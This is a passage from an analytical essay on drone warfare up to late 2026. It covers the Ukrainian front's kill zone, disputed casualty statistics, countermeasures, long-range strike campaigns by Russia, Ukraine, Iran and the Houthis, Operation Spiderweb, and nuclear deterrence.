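Pettyjohn's CNAS study covers small drones only up to August 2023, when Ukraine was making far fewer of them than it does now. She found that they were most important for finding artillery targets and correcting artillery fire. An FPV drone had about six times the range of the most advanced anti-tank missile, but it usually only disabled a vehicle, which artillery or aircraft then destroyed. Even a large number of small drones could not match an artillery barrage. Several pilots flew different types of drone together in "stacks", coordinating by radio or software. Jamming was the best defence against the drones.

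Several of these findings have held. Each side still copies the other quickly, and attacking is still difficult but not impossible. Calcara and colleagues' claim that drones do not favour the attacker looks right for Ukraine, where people now argue mainly about how much drones favour the defender. Close combat has also continued. Russian troops entered the town of Kostiantynivka in October 2025 and were still fighting in its streets a year later, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

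Pettyjohn's ranking of artillery above drones has not held, at least for casualties. Jamming is no longer a sufficient defence, because many drones don't use a radio link. Drones also no longer seem to need expensive supporting equipment, since an FPV crew can work from a cellar. But the crew still needs other people and sensors to tell it where to fly.

### How the kill zone works

By October 2026 the front was more than 700 miles long, and drones dominated a band roughly 10 to 20 miles wide along it, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). Soldiers call this band the kill zone. A military analyst cited in DonPress' *Военный аналитик назвал особенности украинской килл-зоны на фронте* (2026) describes Ukraine's part of it as a layered system that reaches tens of kilometres into Russian-held territory. It has no sharp edge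 because drones vary in range.

Reconnaissance drones watch the ground day and night, and their thermal cameras can make a warm body easier to spot in the dark than in daylight. A Ukrainian brigade spokesman told NPR that one group needed four hours to walk a kilometre, because its members hid each time they heard a drone.

Ukraine's Delta system shares drone video by combining it with intercepted signals, acoustic sensor data, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one map. Zagorodnyuk writes that this reduces the time between finding a target and attacking it to minutes, sometimes seconds. An FPV drone can stay in the air only briefly, so its crew needs to know where the target is before launching. He thinks the drone can be simple because it only has to carry out the final attack.

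The strike may come from an FPV drone, a larger drone that drops bombs, or artillery. Mines make these weapons more effective by restricting where vehicles can go and stopping some in view of the drones. A large force is easy to see and takes time to assemble, so it usually comes under attack before it reaches the enemy's infantry.

Both armies have therefore spread out. Russian assault groups often consist of a handful of soldiers, on foot or on light vehicles. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front, hidden underground in groups of two to four. At that density, the whole 700-mile front would have fewer than 7,000 people in its most forward positions. These soldiers mainly report Russian movements to drone crews farther back, who do most of the killing. Lee says the forward soldiers are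 not really there to stop an attack. Ground robots bring them some of their ammunition and carry out some of the wounded.

Such a thin line has gaps, and Russian soldiers slip through them, but staying is harder. In October 2026 Russian infiltrators entered ten settlements, while Ukrainian forces cleared or liberated eleven, according to figures from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reported by NV.

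Bad weather also helps the attacker. On 13 November 2026 Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 Russian soldiers hit that day, down from 688 the day before. Attacking exposes more soldiers, so without the fog the number would probably have risen. One foggy day is weak evidence, but it fits what happened at Shusha.

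### What share of casualties drones cause

Ukrainian estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones rose from about 70 per cent in early 2025 to 96 per cent a year later, though the estimates don't all measure the same thing.

| Share attributed to drones | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | RUSI, February 2025 | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, not people |
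| About 70% | A Ukrainian member of parliament, March 2025 | Casualties in both armies |
| Over 80% | Zagorodnyuk, April 2026 | Russian casualties inflicted by drone units |
| 96% | Ukrainian defence ministry, for March 2026 | Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, in the ministry's count |

The first figure comes from Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds's RUSI report *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, and the second from a member of parliament's defence committee who spoke to the New York Times. Press reports have also given figures of about 90 per cent, but such a figure means little unless we know what its source counted.

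Some of the increase is very probably real. Ukraine had far more drones in 2026 than in early 2025, and it was short of both artillery ammunition and infantry for much of the war. But the way officials count casualties may also favour drones. An FPV drone films its own attack, while a shell that lands in a wood at night may kill people without anyone recording it. If officials count mostly filmed casualties, they will miss more of those caused by artillery and mines. Ukraine also gives drone units points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for equipment. This encourages units to keep records, but also to claim hits in doubtful cases.

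The ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October 2026, with a peak of almost 34,000 in March, according to *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from the Ukrainian army's news agency, ArmyInform, gives the same total. If drones caused 96 per cent of Russian losses in March, total losses that month were about 35,000.

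In October, however, NV reports total Russian casualties of more than 54,000. A drone count equal to March's would be only 63 per cent of that. The ministry published its tally a few days before the month ended, so the final figure may have been higher. Even so, the ministry and the General Staff are probably counting different things, since other weapons seem unlikely to have suddenly become so much deadlier.

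Ukraine's General Staff estimated a record 68,104 Russian losses in November, but it is unclear which wounds count as a loss. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) describes the losses as killed and wounded, while Smart and Pfarrer's *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (2026) describes them as "killed or seriously wounded". Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, reported hitting more than 20,000 Russian soldiers that month, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). That is about 29 per cent of the General Staff's figure, but many other Ukrainian brigades have their own drone units.

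All the figures for 2026 come from Ukraine and cover only Russian losses. Drones plausibly cause a large majority of Russian casualties, but 96 per cent is probably too high as a share of everyone killed or wounded at the front.

### How many drones hit their targets

Drones can cause most of the casualties even if most of them miss. Watling and Reynolds estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on location and pilot skill. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it, though FPVs were more effective against infantry.

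Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for about six months in a Ukrainian drone unit, kept his own statistics and published them in War on the Rocks in June 2025. In 43 per cent of his unit's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. The crew also had to decline some missions because of weather, jamming or technical faults, which didn't waste a drone but left the infantry without help. With those missions included, the success rate was 20 to 30 per cent.

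Jajcay was more troubled that most of his unit's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit. In fewer than 10% of missions, the FPV drone did something no other weapon could do. He thought the army would often have been better off with more mortars. His data come from one unit, and mostly from radio-controlled drones, so they may not describe the whole front in 2026.

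A rough calculation for 2026 gives a similar result. The ministry's figure of 302,000 casualties works out at about 1,000 a day. The Hoover Institution's figure of 9,000 drones used each day would mean about nine drones per casualty, or $4,500 if each drone cost $500. Many of those drones were attacking vehicles or buildings, or only observing, so this does not mean that eight out of nine missed. Biddle's uncertain estimate for Ukrainian artillery was eight casualties per hundred rounds, or about twelve rounds per casualty. A modern artillery shell usually costs several times as much as an FPV drone, so drones don't have to be very reliable to be worth buying.

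Mines make it harder to decide which weapon to credit for a vehicle's loss. Mandle (2026), in the US Army War College article *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, reports that most FPV strikes on armoured vehicles come after mines or anti-tank missiles have stopped them, and that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles. The RUSI figure of 60 to 70 per cent is higher, but it covers all small drones and counts damaged vehicles as well as destroyed ones.

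If mines stop 70 of 100 vehicles and drones then burn 60 of those 70, one analyst could correctly say that drones destroyed 60 per cent of the vehicles, and another that mines stopped 70 per cent. Removing either weapon would probably save more vehicles than its share suggests, because drones can easily hit stopped vehicles, and crews under drone attack have little chance to clear a path through the mines.

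### From jamming to cable to interceptors

A radio-controlled FPV drone needs one link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. As the drone dives, trees and buildings block the signal from the pilot, just as the drone gets closest to any jammer on the target. Many drones therefore fail in the last few seconds. Pilots responded by changing frequencies and using other drones to relay the signal. Jammers then had to cover more frequencies, which takes more power and equipment and can also disrupt friendly drones.

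The fibre-optic cable was a more complete answer. It defeats jamming and hides the drone from detectors that pick up radio signals. Russia began using these drones on a large scale in 2024, and Zagorodnyuk says it is still especially active with them. But the spool of cable adds weight, so the drone can carry less explosive or fewer batteries, and the cable can catch on trees or break. These problems get worse as the cable gets longer.

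Soldiers then needed ways to stop the drone itself. Both armies have hung nets over roads, and soldiers carry shotguns. Mandle reports that Russian troops improvised shot by filling rifle cartridges with ball bearings, which rarely did any damage. During the period that the CNAS study covers, both sides also used tracking software to find drone pilots and attacked them. Pilots are harder to find when the drone emits no radio signal, although a reconnaissance drone may still see the crew or its vehicle.

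Interceptor drones are the latest countermeasure. A crew detects an enemy drone, usually with a small radar, then flies an interceptor into it or detonates the interceptor beside it. This is easiest against reconnaissance drones, which may stay in the air for hours. An FPV drone flies low and fast and may reach its target within minutes, so there is often no time to launch an interceptor. But shooting down reconnaissance drones also protects troops from FPV drones, because the FPV crews then don't know where to send their drones.

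Drones that use satellite communications have a different weakness, since the company that owns the satellites can cut them off. Zagorodnyuk writes that Russian pilots had used Starlink to steer long-range drones by live video far beyond the front, and that Ukraine restricted this use in February 2026.

None of these measures has made it safe to drive near the front again, but an army that stopped changing its drones would probably lose its effectiveness within months.

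### The case for a revolution, and the replies

Zagorodnyuk's main example of an established method that no longer works is control of the air. NATO doctrine assumes that once an air force has defeated the enemy's aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles, ground forces can gather and move. Zagorodnyuk argues that the air now has several layers, so an air force could control the sky at 10,000 metres while thousands of drones still fly at 100 metres. Fast jets are poorly suited to finding these drones, and the jets' missiles cost too much to use against them.

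He also argues that Ukrainian brigades are organised to adapt faster than Western armies. They repair and modify their own drones, stay in direct contact with manufacturers, and share successful changes through personal contacts and messaging groups. A Western army that has to write a requirement, hold a competition and wait years for delivery can't keep up, and some contracts don't even allow soldiers to repair their own equipment.

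Zagorodnyuk also points out that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces but inflict over 80 per cent of enemy casualties. Taken at face value, this means a member of a drone unit causes about sixteen times as many casualties as another soldier (80/20 divided by 20/80). But most soldiers in any army supply, treat, transport or protect others, and the infantry who report targets to drone crews deserve some of the credit. The figure shows how much Ukraine depends on its drone units, but not that replacing the other soldiers with drone pilots would make the army sixteen times as deadly.

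Zagorodnyuk agrees that shortages of aircraft and infantry drove Ukraine to use drones, but says the results matter for other armies too. A method can certainly be useful whatever the reason for inventing it, but it is less clear that a country with a powerful air force would face the same problem from enemy drones, because its aircraft could bomb the depots, workshops and vehicles that drone crews depend on. Calcara and colleagues would expect such an air force to do much better than either side's has in Ukraine.

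Mandle, a postdoctoral fellow at the Army War College, argues that small drones are not revolutionary because they have not changed strategic outcomes, are losing effectiveness to countermeasures, and still depend on people. He notes that Ukraine can make millions of drones and still runs short of soldiers. But he thinks fully autonomous swarms could be revolutionary, because defenders who rely on human reactions would be too slow to stop them.

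His article appeared on 31 August 2026, but much of its evidence is older. It treats announcements from December 2024 as recent and cites predictions that both sides would have to discuss peace in 2025. His figure of 10 to 15 per cent for vehicles may therefore describe a period when Ukraine had many fewer drones. He also expected countermeasures to make drones less effective, but this hasn't been borne out so far, since the ministry was still attributing about 1,000 casualties a day to drones in 2026.

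Mandle also says that drones have not changed how armies are organised, because he sees it as a return to normal after a period of improvisation that Russia has put its drone units under central control and Ukraine has created the Unmanned Systems Forces. But creating a new branch of the armed forces for one kind of weapon seems more like the organisational change that Marshall and Krepinevich meant when they defined a revolution in military affairs.

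Mandle's point about strategic outcomes is stronger, but he judges drones by whether they have produced a victory, which is much less likely when both armies have them. Zagorodnyuk's standard is whether an army that ignored drones could still compete, and on the front in Ukraine it very probably couldn't.

### Territory and losses in late 2026

The front moved very little in 2026. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said Russia had taken about 1,700 square kilometres during the year, while Russia claimed 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026, not the 6,500*). The Ukrainian figure is roughly 0.3 per cent of Ukraine's area, and even the Russian figure is about 1 per cent.

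In the autumn Russia more or less stopped advancing. According to ISW figures reported by NV, Russian forces took about 140 square kilometres in October and lost 167. It was their second consecutive month of net losses, and ISW concluded that they had lost the initiative along most of the front.

The estimates for November differ. ISW found a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres, according to Smart and Pfarrer, while Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, counted a sixth consecutive weekly net loss for Russia at the end of the month and judged it 80 to 95 per cent likely that the Russian autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength. Some of the disagreement probably arises because mapmakers have to decide what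 counts as captured where a few soldiers hide in cellars and neither side controls the ground between them.

Russian losses were nevertheless higher than ever. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia lost 2,980 troops on 8 November, a record for a single day. Russian forces took or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometres over the month, so the General Staff's estimate of 68,104 losses comes to about 350 per square kilometre, before subtracting the ground they lost elsewhere. Ukraine does not publish comparable figures for its own army, which also faces millions of drones, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers which side is wearing out faster.

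### Stalemate and outcome

Drones did not create the stalemate. The front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, before either army had many FPV drones. Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023 failed mainly because of minefields, trenches, artillery and helicopters, though Russia also used some FPV drones. Attacking through deep minefields would still be hard even if neither side had drones.

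Drones have probably done a lot to prolong it, however. Fewer than ten soldiers per mile, armed only with rifles and a few machine guns, could not hold a line against a much larger army. Ukraine can defend so thinly because drone crews several miles back can hit anyone who crosses. This is the best evidence from the ground war that drones affect who wins. They seem to have helped an outnumbered country avoid defeat, which is more than Calcara and colleagues expected drones to do for a weaker side. Foreign money and weapons, fortifications and Russian mistakes also helped, and nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed.

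Drones can also help an attacker. In early 2025 Russian crews used fibre-optic drones to cut the main supply road to the Ukrainian troops who had invaded Russia's Kursk region. In March, after Russian and North Korean infantry also attacked, Ukraine lost most of the territory it held there. The method was slow, and it worked because the Ukrainians depended on very few roads. Russia has tried to isolate Ukrainian towns in a similar way, but this did not produce a breakthrough in 2026.

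Some conditions in Ukraine are unusually good for drones. Much of the front crosses open farmland with narrow tree lines, where people have few places to hide. The front has also moved so little that crews know every path and ruined house in their area. Forests, mountains and large cities would give attackers more cover, and in a faster war drone crews would have to keep moving.

The war has produced millions of drone flights, so researchers can learn a good deal about how often drones hit, which defences work and how quickly crews adapt. But it is still only one case for studying who wins wars. Syria is a very different case. When the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, it had help from 150 drones and Ukrainian FPV pilots, according to early reports cited by Mandle. The rebels took Damascus in less than two weeks, mostly because Assad's army would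 not fight.

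## Observed wars: long-range strikes and attacks at sea

Long-range drones let a state hit cities, refineries and ports without first defeating the enemy's army. People once expected the same of bombers, and later of nuclear weapons. Since 2022, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and the Houthis have all tried to pressure an enemy this way, on land or at sea. These attacks have done a lot of economic damage and won some limited concessions, but no government has surrendered.

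### Russia's raids on Ukraine

Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities and power stations in the autumn of 2022, usually together with missiles. By mid-2024 it had occupied, destroyed or damaged more than half of Ukraine's generating capacity. Missiles did much of the damage, since their warheads are far larger. The number of drones then grew quickly, and in April 2026 Zagorodnyuk described raids of almost 1,000 drones in a night.

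In November 2026 Russia launched 6,421 drones in its night raids, and Ukraine brought down 5,284 of them, or 82 per cent. These totals come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a pseudonymous tally of official reports. A General Staff count in h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) gives 83 per cent for the last full week of the month.

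Ukraine is much better at stopping older types of drone than jet-powered Shaheds. In that week it shot down 77 per cent of the jet-powered Shaheds and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Over the whole month, jet-powered drones made up 44 per cent of the drones launched at night but about two-thirds of those that got through.

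According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), Ukraine flew nearly 55 per cent more interceptor-drone missions in March than in February, and by May its interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, then cut back. It sent about 350 jet-powered drones in June and about 1,500 in July. The share that Ukraine shot down fell, and its manufacturers had to refine and mass-produce new interceptors.

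Even Ukraine's own counts differ. For October, the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shahed-family attack drones and decoys, while the Armed Forces' *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives a total about a third lower. The two counts probably include different types of drone, so interception rates are safer to compare within one source than between sources.

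If each of the 1,137 drones that got through in November's night raids carried 50 kilograms of explosive, they delivered about 57 tonnes. By the formula used earlier for the Hiroshima bomb, their combined blast area was about a quarter of that bomb's, spread over a month and a large country. The estimate is rough, because some of these drones were decoys and others carried heavier warheads.

Russian strikes of all kinds killed 534 civilians in October, according to a headline on h.ua. German bombing of Britain killed somewhat under 900 civilians a month on average over the Second World War, but Britain's population was larger, so the rates per head are similar. Britain did not give in, and Ukraine has not either, but Russia has made Ukraine keen on a truce that would protect its power grid.

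### Ukraine's strikes on refineries and Moscow

Ukraine now appears to launch more long-range drones than Russia. The Russian defence ministry claimed to have shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, including 1,441 in a single night. It doesn't publish the number that got through, so outsiders can't calculate an interception rate. Owl Insight considers the Russian figures heavily manipulated because videos of successful strikes keep appearing.

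Refineries are good targets for drones with small warheads because they are full of fuel and can't move, and a modest explosion in the right place can disable a distillation column that takes months to replace. In September Ukraine hit a refinery in Moscow. In November it attacked 15 refineries, as far away as Perm near the Urals, according to *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November* (Zoria, 2026).

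*Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, puts the fall in Russian refining since late October at 45 per cent, from more than 700,000 tonnes a day to about 400,000. The fall looks larger because it is measured from a point after Ukraine had eased its strikes for about two weeks in October, which gave refineries time to recover. The November average was above 500,000 tonnes a day, only 5 to 10 per cent below the September and October levels.

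The fall is larger when measured from 2024, when Russia refined about 730,000 tonnes a day. In the autumn of 2026 it was refining roughly a quarter to 30 per cent less. Petrol rationing had reached 59 Russian regions by August, according to a headline in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026), and some regions brought restrictions back in November. Yet Russia kept exporting diesel (Murdoch, *Reuters*, 2026), so its army is unlikely to run short of it soon.

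On 11 October President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire on energy targets, but neither Russia nor Ukraine confirmed it. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said the next day that Ukraine would stop hitting refineries only if Russia stopped hitting the power grid, because Ukraine's only refinery was already badly damaged (Fornusek 2026, *'We have one refinery'*). Ukraine held back for a fortnight, then both sides intensified their attacks. This is the kind of coercive bargaining Schelling described, but over a much smaller prize. Each country hurts the other enough to make an energy truce attractive, but not enough to make it abandon the war.

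### Iran's drones and the interceptors spent on them

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran and its allied militias launched about 4,400 long-range drones before a ceasefire on 7 April, and the defenders stopped about 90 per cent, according to The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Half of the drones were fired at the United Arab Emirates (UAE). By 8 March the UAE had reported 1,422 drones and 1,342 interceptions, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that it then released less detail. The high interception rates come mainly from the defenders themselves, though CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found them consistent with Ukraine's experience.

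By 30 March the Gulf states had used at least 2,400 interceptors against almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). Drones may have caused only a small part of the interceptor shortage, although people often cite such totals as proof that cheap drones exhaust expensive defences. Crews commonly fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile, so the missiles alone could account for about 2,400. Fighters, helicopters and guns can also shoot down Shaheds without using interceptors.

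The shortage was serious. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America estimated that Bahrain had fired up to 87 per cent of its Patriot missiles, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 per cent and Qatar about 40 per cent, Fox News reported. In July an unnamed American official told Turse (*Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, 2026) that US forces were letting some missiles and drones through when they judged that no American lives were at risk. Rebuilding the stocks could take three years or more. Ukraine, which needs Patriots against Russian ballistic missiles, was also running short, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026).

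Crowded skies also caused accidents. On 1 March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during heavy Iranian fire, The Jerusalem Post reports.

In the first week, Iran used drones less to do direct military damage than to disrupt infrastructure and make the defenders waste interceptors, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Iran later chose its targets more selectively. A RUSI analyst quoted in The i Paper's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026) saw a deliberate pattern of attacks on radars, communications, air bases and aircraft. A drone carried out the war's deadliest strike on American soldiers, killing six in Kuwait. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 3 December describes a Pentagon investigation into the strike.

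The economic effects were larger. Iran's drones and missiles together cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 per cent and almost stopped commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Russia fired more than 10,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine over nearly the same period and achieved much less, although a similar share were intercepted. The Washington Institute attributes the difference to geography, since many of the Gulf's most valuable targets lie within 100 to 300 kilometres of Iranian launch sites.

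American and Israeli bombing did not eliminate Iran's drones. In late March the US military said Iran's launch rate had fallen by more than 90 per cent, and it later estimated it had damaged or destroyed as much as 85 per cent of the drone arsenal and industry. Yet on the day of the ceasefire, Iran and its militias carried out around 137 drone attacks, slightly more than their daily average for the war. This supports the earlier suggestion that a drone force could survive a first strike.

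It is harder to say who won. The two sides reached a preliminary pact in June (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, 2026). It broke down within a month, and the United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports (Arab News, *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships*, 2026). On 4 December Iran was still insisting on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, while the US military said it had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out through it (CBS News, *Live Updates*, 4 December).

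The Breaking Defense opinion article *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) called the June deal "a draw at best" for the United States after six weeks of extremely intense bombing. If that is right, the world's richest air force could not coerce Iran either, so the failure to coerce is not limited to cheap weapons.

Iran may have had more influence on its neighbours. Some Gulf states refused to let the United States launch attacks from their territory. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an American official who said bases in Bahrain and Kuwait may have suffered more because those countries allowed such attacks. Fear of Iranian retaliation is an obvious motive for refusing, though the governments could have had others.

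### The Houthi attacks on shipping

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023 and demanded that Israel end its war in Gaza. They used aerial drones, explosive boats and anti-ship missiles. By early 2025 they had attacked more than 100 ships, sunk two and killed at least four sailors. Western warships shot down most of the weapons that came near them. The US Navy fired about 220 missiles and 160 large-gun rounds in the first fifteen months.

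Very few ships sank, but traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half. Shipping companies yield to threats much more easily than governments do. In early 2024, insurers were charging up to about 1 per cent of a ship's value for one passage, or about $1 million for a $100 million ship. Sailing round Africa cost about the same in extra fuel and avoided the danger of attack. A small chance of being hit was therefore enough to make many companies avoid the route, even with a high interception rate.

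The United States bombed the Houthis for about seven weeks in the spring of 2025, then agreed to stop if they left American ships alone. This was a concession by a nuclear power to a movement in one of the world's poorest countries, but the United States had much less at stake than a country defending its own territory. Israel, whose policy the Houthis most wanted to change, continued the war in Gaza. The Houthis sank two more merchant ships that July.

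### Ukraine's naval drones and the Black Sea Fleet

When Russia invaded, its Black Sea Fleet closed Ukraine's ports, and Ukraine had almost no navy. Two Ukrainian anti-ship missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022. Reason's *Ukraine's Drones Just Took Down a Chunk of Russia's Bomber Fleet* credits Turkish TB2 drones with helping, but at most they helped to find the ship or distract its crew.

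Ukraine first sent a group of explosive drone boats into the harbour at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, in October 2022. Pilots steer the boats by satellite link and send several at the same ship, so that later boats can hit a hole made by the first. In early 2024 Ukraine sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship this way within five weeks. Even an attack with ten boats at $250,000 each would have cost $2.5 million, far less than the ship. Russian crews destroyed many other drone boats, but no reliable interception rate exists.

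Russia moved most of its larger ships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, farther east, and stopped patrolling the western Black Sea. In August 2023 Ukraine opened its own shipping route along the western coast without Russia's consent, and within about six months its seaborne exports were close to their pre-war volume.

This is the clearest strategic success of any campaign described here, but drones were not the only cause. British, French and Ukrainian missiles hit ships, a submarine in dry dock and the fleet's headquarters, and Russia could not replace its losses from other fleets because Turkey had closed the straits to warships. Ukraine did not gain control of the sea. Russian ships and submarines could still fire cruise missiles from safer waters, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 12 Kalibrs, a type launched by these vessels, among the missiles intercepted in October 2026.

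### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, attacked Russia's long-range bombers at their bases. Its agents had smuggled small quadcopters into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which ordinary trucks carried close to the airfields. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Pilots in Ukraine steered them over Russian mobile phone networks, and the SBU said that software could take over if the connection failed. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and prepared for eighteen months.

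The drones hit aircraft at Olenya in the Arctic, at Belaya in Siberia (more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine) and at two bases closer to Moscow. Russia had built its air defences to stop bombers and missiles coming from abroad, so drones launched from a few kilometres away bypassed most of those defences.

The SBU claimed that 41 aircraft were "damaged or destroyed", according to Aviacionline's *SBU reveals footage from Operation "Spiderweb" against Russian bombers*. Some reports gave this as 41 destroyed. Analysts then compared satellite images and drone footage. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* and Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb* report counts from several bases, while Militarnyi's *Operation Spider's Web* covers the two worst hit. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) gives American officials' estimate.

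| Reported by | Basis | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Aviacionline | SBU claim | 41 damaged or destroyed |
| bne IntelliNews | US officials | About 20 hit, of which 10 or 11 destroyed |
| The Insider | Satellite images; drone footage | 15 destroyed; up to 23 |
| Militarnyi | Satellite images of Belaya and Olenya | 13 destroyed, including a transport aircraft |
| Ukrinform | RFE/RL's study of images and footage | At least 11 strategic bombers destroyed |

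Ukraine probably destroyed between 10 and 15 aircraft, and the counts agree fairly well. At Olenya, Janes used radar images to identify four Tu-95 bombers and one transport aircraft as destroyed, and The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* also found signs of five destroyed aircraft. The number damaged is less certain, because satellite images may not show a small hole in a wing, but the claim of 41 looks about double the true number.

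Ukraine said that 41 aircraft were 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers, which implies a total of about 120, so eleven bombers would be about 9 per cent. That is still a large loss from an attack by 117 small drones, particularly as Russia no longer builds either of the main types that burned. bne IntelliNews describes the 41 aircraft as a third of Russia's means of delivering nuclear weapons, but that share leaves out its land-based missiles and submarines, which carry most of its strategic warheads.

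### Bombers, mobile missiles and submarines

Bombers parked in the open are vulnerable because they are large, thin-skinned and full of fuel, and anyone with commercial satellite images can find their bases. An air force can respond with shelters, nets, guns and frequent moves between airfields. These measures are not technically difficult, but they cost money, and American bombers are often parked in the open too.

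Mobile missiles would be harder to attack. Russia carries many of its intercontinental missiles on large trucks. In their garrisons, these have some of the same weaknesses as bombers, but they can leave and hide in forests. A small charge could disable a truck or its missile, but the drone has to find it first. Suppose a launcher could be anywhere in 10,000 square kilometres, and a drone searches a strip 500 metres wide at 100 kilometres an hour. The drone covers 50 square kilometres an hour, so 200 drones could search the whole area in an hour. Trees, decoys and darkness would make the real task much harder, and the attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers before any could fire. Drones that recognise targets by themselves could still make hiding riskier, a trend that worries Lieber and Press.

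Of the nuclear forces, submarines at sea are the safest from drones. Cameras and radio signals don't work far underwater, and a small underwater drone is too slow and runs out of battery too soon to search an ocean. Submarines are easier to reach in port. In December 2025, Ukraine said that an underwater drone had badly damaged a conventionally armed Russian submarine at Novorossiysk, but Russia denied it. Missile silos have heavy concrete and steel lids that a few kilograms of explosive would not break.

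An attack like Spiderweb could therefore badly weaken one part of a large nuclear arsenal without coming close to disarming its owner. A country that relied on a few bombers, or on one or two submarines that were usually in harbour, would have more reason to worry.

### Nuclear-armed states that held back

Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows it to consider nuclear use if an enemy disrupts its nuclear forces' ability to respond, or launches a massive air attack, including by drone, across its border. Spiderweb and the nights with more than 1,000 Ukrainian drones arguably met one or both conditions. In May 2024 Ukraine had also hit a radar that warns Russia of incoming nuclear missiles. Russia called Spiderweb terrorism, according to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers*, and replied with further conventional raids.

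Other nuclear powers have behaved similarly. The United States did not use nuclear weapons when Iranian drones killed its soldiers. Neither did Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its arsenal, after repeated Iranian attacks. India and Pakistan launched hundreds of drones at each other in May 2025 and stopped fighting after four days. In September 2025, nineteen Russian drones entered Poland, an ally of three nuclear powers. NATO sent aircraft to intercept them, which Zagorodnyuk says cost far more than the drones.

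A likely explanation is that drones did too little damage to make nuclear use worthwhile. A nuclear strike would not have stopped the next raid, and it would have risked retaliation or the loss of important partners. This fits the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons deter major wars but leave room for smaller attacks. It also means that nuclear weapons give a country rather little protection against drones.

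The record doesn't prove that such attacks are safe. Tens of thousands of drones provide far fewer independent tests, because a handful of leaders made only a few decisions about how to respond. Those leaders might decide differently if drones killed thousands of people in a day or appeared to be the first stage of a nuclear attack.

### What bombing has achieved before

The political scientist Robert Pape studied the major air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians, from denial, which makes the enemy expect its military strategy to fail. He found that punishment with conventional weapons almost never made governments give up important aims. Modern states can absorb a great deal of damage, and bombing often makes people angrier with the attacker than with their own leaders. Denial sometimes worked.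 Pape made an exception for nuclear weapons in his conclusion about punishment.

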